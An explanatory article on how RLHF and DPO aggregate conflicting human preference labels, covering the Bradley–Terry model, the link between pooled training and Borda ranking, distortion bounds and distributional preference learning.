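# Aggregating conflicting human feedback in preference learning, and testing it with simulated teachers

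## How does a system learn from comparisons, and when do teachers conflict?

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two things the system has done and picks the better one, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what people pick. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it, such as giving helpful answers. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in building chatbots.

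The judgements usually come from many people, who may disagree about, for example, whether a short or a long answer is better. The developer generally ends up with one system, so the training procedure has to resolve these disagreements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group's preferences combine into one decision, calls such a procedure an aggregation rule. It turns several people's preferences into one ranking, reward or behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that standard methods treat the people who give feedback as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Developers who use these methods are therefore applying an aggregation rule that they did not explicitly choose.

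A teacher is any person or program that gives feedback for training, and a rater is a human teacher. A policy is a system's trained behaviour, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action or response.

### From comparisons to scores

The modern procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the clip they preferred. They could also call the two equal or decline to compare them. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. With 700 judgements per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real reward. The team asked for comparisons because people compared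 clips more consistently than they scored them numerically.

Language-model developers applied the same design to text. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking supplied a comparison for every pair, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Anthropic had crowd workers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The workers chose the more helpful and honest response or, in a separate exercise meant to expose bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

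Comparisons cover only the outputs that somebody has looked at. To score new outputs, developers fit a reward model, a function (in practice a neural network) that assigns each output a number r. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Because only differences count, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

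Fitting means choosing the scores under which the recorded choices are least surprising. The loss that training minimises is

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

summed over all comparisons. A choice that the reward model predicted with a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a choice that went against a gap of 3 adds about 3.05.

This formula has no term for who made a choice. Pooled training fits one reward model or policy to everyone's labels without tracking who gave each one. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 60 choose A. The best-fitting gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41. One hesitant rater who chose A 60 times out of 100 would produce the same gap.

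### From scores to behaviour

The last stage trains a policy to earn high scores. Reinforcement learning, a procedure of trial and error, adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy, and π_ref is the model from which training started. The second term is a penalty for drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero while the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

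*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores can be badly wrong for other outputs. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

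Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and computing it is too expensive to be practical. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss becomes

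L(π) = − Σ log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Training can minimise this loss directly, without reinforcement learning. The loss still penalises drift implicitly through π_ref, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO is simpler to run than the longer procedure, but in its standard form it pools conflicting labels in the same way.

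### Four sources of conflicting labels

Two raters can give opposite labels to the same pair for different reasons. The simplest is that one of them made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong answer or skimming a long response when tired. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make some errors even when one clip is obviously better. The true rate may be higher in language tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators responded inconsistently about 25% of the time across four such tasks.

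Averaging is the right way to handle slips, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If three raters intend the same label and each gives it 75% of the time, the majority label is correct about 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the pairs that enough labellers had judged.

Raters also differ in skill. A beginner comparing two pieces of code might pick the one with neater comments even though it crashes, while an experienced programmer would pick the other. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) add in *The Expertise Problem* that one teacher's reliability can vary between parts of the same task, whereas the usual algorithms assume that all feedback comes from one distribution. Bai and colleagues found that their crowd workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that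 did not work, which a quick check would have exposed. Such comparisons still have a correct answer, but weighting all raters equally is a poor way to find it, particularly where beginners outnumber experts. Dawid and Skene introduced a better method in 1979, which estimates each annotator's error rates and the hidden true labels together. Models of this family assume that each item has a single true label, as Xu and Jurgens stress.

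The third source is information that influences the rater but never reaches the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, a term they also use for the other sources. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it. A reward model that took family income as an input could serve both groups, so their preferences don't really conflict.

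The missing information can also be which criterion the rater had in mind. When asked which of two responses is better overall, one person may think mainly of usefulness and another of safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. Even with the criteria separated, roughly a third of the paired judgements conflicted.

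Once all of that has been ruled out, the remaining source of conflict is opposed values. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religion, and two raters compare a joke with a polite refusal. Both raters understand the request, would give the same answer tomorrow, and would not change their minds if they learned more facts, but one prefers the joke and the other prefers the refusal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) identifies refusals as a recurring subject of disagreement in real preference data, along with length, format and taste.

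The majority label estimates what raters meant when they disagree only because of slips, but when their values are opposed there is no common intention to estimate, and averaging decides who gets their way. That decision can be far more lopsided than the 60–40 split in the votes. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and β is 0.1. The exact solution above then makes A about 58 times as likely as B, so the policy produces A 98% of the time. This is excellent if the 40 votes for B were mistakes, since training has filtered them out, but if they came from people who want B, those people almost never get it. Real training runs may not reach the exact solution, but the example is not extreme, because Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their final policies, which amplifies differences in reward even more. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation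 errors which look minor in the reward model can grow when a policy optimises against it.

Averaging can still be defended. A shared product has to respond somehow even when people disagree, and counting every label equally is simple and resembles majority rule. But the labels don't record how much each person cares. Bai and colleagues did let workers indicate the strength of a preference; they dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that the average labeller is always the right target, and suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of that group's labellers might deserve more weight. They also accept that no single system can match everyone's preferences. Equal weighting is therefore one answer to a question about fairness, and someone can reject it without making a statistical error.

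### Early measurements of agreement

The laboratories that developed these methods reported how often their raters agreed. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data for OpenAI's summarisation model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% (±1.5) agreement among the labellers who supplied training data and 77.3% (±1.3) among a separate group who supplied none. The often-repeated figure of about 73% comes from the 72.6% result. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor.

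The gap between 73% and 63% is weak evidence of a difference between the two groups of raters, because OpenAI's figure measures agreement among labellers and Anthropic's measures agreement between crowd workers and researchers. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers partly for their agreement with researchers and gave them detailed instructions, while Anthropic chose workers mainly for the quality of their writing and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's figure also rested on about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. All these numbers date from 2020 to 2022, and later studies have examined much more closely what raters disagree about.

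An agreement rate also cannot be used to identify the source of conflict. Raters would agree 73% of the time if they all shared the same preferences and each made mistakes about 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes and every question divided them 84 to 16. The two sources can be hard to separate even on close inspection. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels for 500 items, then reviewed their own and one another's explanations, and real errors were often hidden among legitimate differences in interpretation.

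Discussion helps to separate disagreements caused by mistakes from those caused by different values. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Much of their disagreement probably came from details that one of them had missed. However, they were unlikely to hold sharply opposed values about summaries because they had worked out the criteria for a good summary together, and discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure. Most comparisons in both OpenAI projects had a single labeller, so ordinary training data don't allow this check.

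Conflicts also arise when the raters are language models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples they judged from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

Nobody can determine a rater's true preferences from the labels, so researchers also run experiments with simulated teachers, programs that give feedback based on preferences the researcher already knows. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used a program that picked whichever clip had earned the higher reward. Because the researcher knows each teacher's preferences, they can measure how well the finished policy serves each one, including those the aggregation rule overruled.

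## What does a single reward model learn from teachers who disagree?

When teachers compare only two responses, a reward model trained on their pooled feedback gives the higher score to the one most teachers prefer. With three or more responses, it can give the highest score to one response even though most teachers prefer the same alternative to it.

Suppose 60% of teachers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is a Condorcet winner, the social choice term for an option that wins every head-to-head vote. Yet a reward model fitted to a large sample of these comparisons puts B first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people and three colours, where three people like blue best but training favours red.

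The explanation is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random teacher prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. A's score is 0.6, the average of 0.6 and 0.6, and B's is 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
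| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Only differences between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to 0. The fitted rewards give the wrong percentage for every pair. They imply that 58% of teachers prefer B to A, when 40% do; that 78% prefer A to C, when 60% do; and that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. But they correctly predict each response's average win rate against the other two, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

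### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Write P(a ≻ b) for the share of teachers who prefer a to b. Assume unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a free score for each response, so that changing one score doesn't force a change in another. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

L(r) = − Σ P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

summed over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to one response's reward is

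∂L/∂r(a) = Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b)],

where the sum runs over a's rivals. At the minimum the derivative is zero for every response, which gives the first-order condition

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a ≻ b).

The left side is the average number of rivals that *a* should beat according to the model, and the right side is the average number that *a* actually beats.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Since σ(0) = ½, adding ½ to both sides turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)) sums over every response b, including a. The right side becomes the Borda score times the number of rivals, plus ½. The function f is the same for all responses, and it increases with t because σ does. So if one response has a higher Borda score than another, f(r) is higher for that response, and so is its reward. Conversely, a higher reward means a higher Borda score.

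The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, which fails if, for instance, one response beats all the others unanimously. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also cover a loss with a penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², which always has exactly one minimum. The penalty adds λt to f, so f still increases and the ranking still follows the Borda score.

The result is much older than RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, the first-order condition appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, in which case the Borda ranking is the true ranking. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the theorem in nearly its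 present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, where teachers' preferences may conflict so much that no single set of rewards could have produced the data.

Skipping the reward model and training with DPO instead makes no difference. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, given enough data, the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

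One argument for choosing B is that no teacher ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and report the usual criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

### The other responses on the list

Without C, the only comparison left is A against B. Teachers prefer A 60–40, so A's reward is higher by about 0.41. Every teacher ranks C below B, but including C changes which of A and B gets the higher reward.

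A can overtake B even if C only becomes rarer. If the developer samples some responses more often than others, each Borda score becomes an average weighted by how often the rivals appear. B leads A only if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. A language model might produce four versions of A for every one of B and one of C, which would cut C's share to a sixth and put A first. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common in generated text, so the reward can depend on how often the model rephrases an answer. More data doesn't help, because the Borda scores themselves have changed.

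Shirali and colleagues estimated how often sampling affects the ranking, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answers to each question as competing responses and inferred rewards for them from the survey results. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough. Because they reconstructed the preferences from survey answers, these figures are only a rough guide to real preference data.

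Teachers can also exploit the dependence on C. If the 60% who favour A falsely report the ranking A, C, B, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters who understand the training procedure a reason to misreport their preferences.

### What optimisation does to a small gap

The reward gap between B and A is only 0.31, but the policy can still learn to give the higher-reward response almost every time. How often it does so depends on β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues call 1/β the tilt strength, since a larger 1/β pushes the policy harder towards high rewards. The table shows the exact solution when the starting model is equally likely to give each response.

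| Probability of | Tilt strength 1 | Tilt strength 5 | Tilt strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 18% | 0.2% |
| B | 51% | 82% | 99.8% |
| C | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| A, if C is removed | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |

A tilt strength of 20 corresponds to a β of 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their summarisation policies. At that setting, adding or removing a response that nobody ranks first switches the policy between almost always giving A and almost always giving B.

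The starting model also matters, because the theorem ranks how much training multiplies each probability, not the final probabilities. If the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then at tilt strength 1 the policy still gives A 83% of the time, although B gains the most in relative terms, rising from 10% to 14%. Stronger optimisation eventually makes B more likely than A. The policy can then concentrate on a few high-reward responses even when the reward model supports a wider range, which Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse.

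### When the fit matches mean utility

Many people would want a shared system to maximise mean utility, which is how much teachers value an outcome on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out when pooled training ranks responses by mean utility. In their model, the value of a response depends on the response and on a hidden context z. If z is the teacher's identity, the model describes a group of people with different preferences.

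Pooled training ranks responses by mean utility if teachers' deviations from the mean are independent, follow the same distribution for every response, and satisfy a mild technical condition. Ordinary noise in people's judgements might come close to meeting these conditions. Opposed values usually don't, because people tend to disagree much more about some responses than others. In the college-advice example from the previous section, information about the Pell Grant matters enormously to a few students and slightly annoys the rest, while most other content divides them much less.

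The fit can rank responses wrongly even when the majority and the mean agree on every pair. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of teachers value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The means are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and majority preferences give the same order. But 90% of teachers prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to either alternative, so b has the highest Borda score (0.65, against 0.60 for a and 0.25 for c).

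Another of their results explains why. A response's Borda score equals its average percentile in the teachers' own rankings, so moving up one place in someone's ranking counts the same whether that person barely notices the difference or depends on it. When a teacher finds most responses middling, percentile changes little with utility at either extreme, and pooled training gives very strong likes and dislikes less weight than mean utility would. This disadvantages the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

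If teachers could report their utilities as numbers, fitting a reward model to those numbers by least squares would recover their mean. But Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people answered less consistently when they had to assign scores.

### How dispersion changes the reward

Shirali and colleagues measure the departure from mean utility on a single pair. Let Δ be the amount by which a teacher values one response above another, and suppose each teacher chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The share of teachers choosing the first response is then the average of σ(Δ). For pooled training to recover mean utility, that share would have to be σ of the average Δ, which is a different number because σ is curved. If Δ̄ is the average and Var(Δ) is the variance across teachers, then approximately

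average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ).

The second derivative σ″ has the opposite sign to Δ̄, so dispersion moves the recorded split towards 50–50. The reward model therefore learns a smaller gap than the true average.

If half the teachers value A above B by 2 and half are indifferent, the average gap is 1. Teachers who all had a gap of 1 would choose A 73% of the time, but this group chooses it 69% of the time, so pooled training learns a gap of 0.80. When teachers differ more, the learned gap can have the opposite sign from the average. If 30% value A above B by 6 and 70% value B above A by 1, the average gap is 1.1 in A's favour, but A wins only 49% of comparisons, so pooled training ranks B higher. The formula is unreliable here, since it predicts that A wins 27% of comparisons. It works best when teachers' preferences are fairly close together.

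Ordinary preference data can't supply the missing variance, because groups with different utilities can produce identical labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two groups of teachers. Every teacher values response A at 0 and always chooses the response they value more. In the first group, half the teachers value response B at 3 and half at −1; in the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both groups split 50–50, but mean utility favours B in the first and A in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for teachers whose choices are noisy, and also show that no estimator of the usual kind can reliably recover the variance from anonymous labels.

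We can estimate how much teachers differ if we know which labels came from the same person. Pairs of labels from one teacher can be used to estimate how likely a teacher is to choose response A both times. If every teacher were equally likely to choose A, this probability would be the square of A's overall share, so a higher probability shows that teachers differ. Shirali and colleagues used this estimate to correct DPO and tested the result in a simulation. It had 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of teacher, whose favourite responses were ten steps apart. The policy with the highest mean utility favours the responses that the two outer types like best. Standard DPO favoured the middle response, while corrected DPO shifted to the outer two.

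They also designed a loss that finds the policy with the highest mean utility, given unlimited data and labels from every type of teacher on every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of the individual odds, which depends on the sum of the utility gaps. With more than three types, every loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the comparisons on which teachers disagree.

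To try this on a language model, Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, then fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as mean utility, and DPO did so for 67.4%. Training on consensus labels, which required drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, raised the figures modestly, to 93.9% and 71.7%. Training on anonymous labels already ranked most pairs correctly in this test, so the theoretical failures need not be frequent.

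Mean utility is itself a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues defend it because only mean utility and weighted versions of it give the same answer for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. They accept that a policymaker might still want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Utilities are also hard to compare between people, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. A teacher who reliably picks the marginally better response appears to care more than one who cares deeply but answers erratically.

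### Learning a distribution instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect hidden context without knowing who gave each label. The reward model outputs a range of possible values for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss when a teacher prefers a to b is

− log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

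where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

DPL uses patterns across many comparisons to infer how much teachers differ in how they value a response. A response that wins about 60% of the time against both weak and strong rivals probably divides teachers, so DPL gives it a wide distribution. This is consistent with the impossibility results because DPL relies on extra assumptions. Its loss treats the values of the two responses as independent draws, even though one teacher judged both. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the estimated distributions are accurate.

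Their main experiment used the same Anthropic data, with the rater's criterion (helpfulness or harmlessness) as the hidden context. At first, the reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, since dangerous requests came mostly from the harmlessness set. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Its labels matched human labels 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model and tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

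| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

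Cautious scoring ranks each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of the mean. A harmful but useful answer has a high mean and a wide spread, so its low end falls below that of a refusal. When DPL ranked responses by the mean, it had a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model, so the improvement came from cautious scoring.

DPL also detected the mixture of criteria. Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness labels lowered r², the share of the variation in value that the response itself explains. In the version with a mean and deviation, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

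The researchers created the conflict in this experiment by deliberately mixing two criteria, and they tested reward models without training chatbots on them. Caution makes sense in that case because a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. If the spread in scores came from people with opposed values, ranking by the bottom 1% would favour the response with the fewest strong opponents, which is a new aggregation rule and needs its own justification.

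### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The theorem still applies, but to data in which every share above 50% has become 100%. A response's Borda score is then the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority. Halpern and colleagues note that ranking options by their number of majority wins is the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the reward model ranks A first.

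The vote removes all information about margins, so a 51–49 split looks the same as unanimity. It also leaves the size of the reward gaps undetermined. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that when all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Penalties on large rewards or early stopping then determine the size of the gap, which affects how strongly the policy favours the winner.

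Small panels only partly switch the rule. In a panel of three random teachers, the majority prefers A to B 65% of the time. If the developer pools the verdicts of many such panels, A's Borda score is 0.65 and B's is 0.68, so B still wins. With panels of five, A's score rises to 0.68 and B's falls to 0.66, so A wins. A developer who collects fewer labels per pair to save money can therefore change the result.

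The distinction between shares and votes also helps reconcile some apparently conflicting claims. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training with a reward model to finding a Copeland winner. In its example, every pair is either unanimous or exactly tied, and the Borda and Copeland rules agree in such cases. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF selects Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, each recorded share is either 0% or 100%, so the two rules also agree.

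But the majority in that result may be a single person. If a random teacher labels each pair in the example, B wins both of its contests 40% of the time and A wins both of its contests 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A large dataset contains many similar pairs with one label each, and a reward model that generalises across them will probably average the labels and so produce the Borda ranking again.

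A developer could train a model to predict the shares P(a ≻ b) and choose the aggregation rule afterwards, instead of having the loss determine it. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that these shares are enough to compute either the Borda or the Copeland ranking. Some other rules need more information. Plurality voting, for example, counts first choices, which can't be determined from pairwise shares.

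## How much can be lost by pooling opposed feedback?

Rankings don't record how strongly each teacher prefers one response to another, and that strength can determine which response has the highest mean utility. In the example from the previous section, 60% of teachers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The table shows two possible sets of utilities for the majority.

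| Majority's utilities for A, B, C | Mean utility of A | Mean utility of B | Mean utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

If teachers always choose the response they value more, the labels are identical in both cases. Pooled training follows the Borda score and ranks B first both times, which is wrong when the majority strongly prefers A to B. A rule that picks the majority's favourite ranks A first both times, which is wrong when the majority only slightly prefers A. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help either rule.

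The loss can be far larger. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.01, and the minority values neither above 0.01. The rankings haven't changed, but A is now worth 0.60 on average and B only 0.01, so choosing B loses almost all of the available value. Choosing A does the same if the minority cares and the majority is nearly indifferent. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without further assumptions, no deterministic rule can limit this loss, and that with many voters the best randomised rule picks a winner uniformly at random.

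### What teachers' mistakes reveal

Real teachers sometimes choose the response they value less, and they do so more often when they value the two almost equally. The rate of these mistakes therefore indicates how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Suppose a teacher chooses x over y with probability σ(η[u(x) − u(y)]), where u is the teacher's utility and η measures how reliably choices follow it. At η = 4.6, a teacher picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. The share of labels favouring A over B is then 59% in the table's first case and 37% in the second. Pooled training on these labels correctly puts A first in the first case and B first in the second.

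But some groups remain impossible to tell apart. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a case in which a minority cares intensely about a single response. For example, 18.7% of teachers might value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At η = 4.6, the minority almost always votes for A and the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. Yet A's mean utility is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081. The labels would look the same if the minority's favourite were B, so a rule that sees one comparison per person can only guess which response the minority favours.

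The cause is again the curvature of σ, which makes strong preferences count for less than their size warrants. Halpern and colleagues point out that every nonlinear link between utility and choice has this problem, even with only two responses.

### The worst case

Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006. It is the largest value, over all possible groups of teachers, of

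best attainable mean utility ÷ mean utility of the chosen policy.

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues worked out how large it is for preference learning when utilities lie between 0 and 1. Their bounds depend on the quantity

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. Nash learning, covered in the next section, achieves exactly D. Pooled training without a penalty for drift always has a distortion above D, but at most D². For large η, its distortion is at least about η. The table gives the values implied by the formulas.

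| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Pooled training, at least | Pooled training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

More reliable teachers make the worst case worse, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal intensity.

The upper bound for pooled training takes only a few steps. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = ¼, and its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. The ratio L/ℓ equals D. Writing U for mean utility, these two slopes bound the share of teachers who prefer x to y:

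η[ℓ·U(x) − L·U(y)] ≤ P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ η[L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)].

Let b be the response with the highest Borda score, a the response with the highest mean utility, and m the average utility of the responses in the comparisons. Since b's Borda score is at least as high as a's, averaging the bounds over all rivals gives L·U(b) + (L − ℓ)·m ≥ ℓ·U(a). b's Borda score is also at least ½, which gives L·U(b) ≥ ℓ·m, or m ≤ (L/ℓ)·U(b). Substituting this bound into the first inequality yields U(a) ≤ (L/ℓ)²·U(b) = D²·U(b).

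Real training also penalises drift from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of pooled training can then grow exponentially with η. In a version of their example with η = 10, nearly all teachers value response Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. Almost every comparison is against Z, which the starting model hardly ever produces. X and Y both lose to Z nearly every time, but the minority gives Y slightly more wins, so the reward model scores Y above X. The penalty prevents the policy from producing Z often, so the policy settles on Y, although X is worth about 500 times as much on average.

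Such a loss requires extreme conditions. Even in this example, the reward model would rank X above Y if either made up more than about one in 20,000 of the sampled responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that teachers compare and those the starting model produces. When pooled training clips rewards to limit extreme scores, distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to ηB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. When the sources match, distortion is proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own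 outputs.

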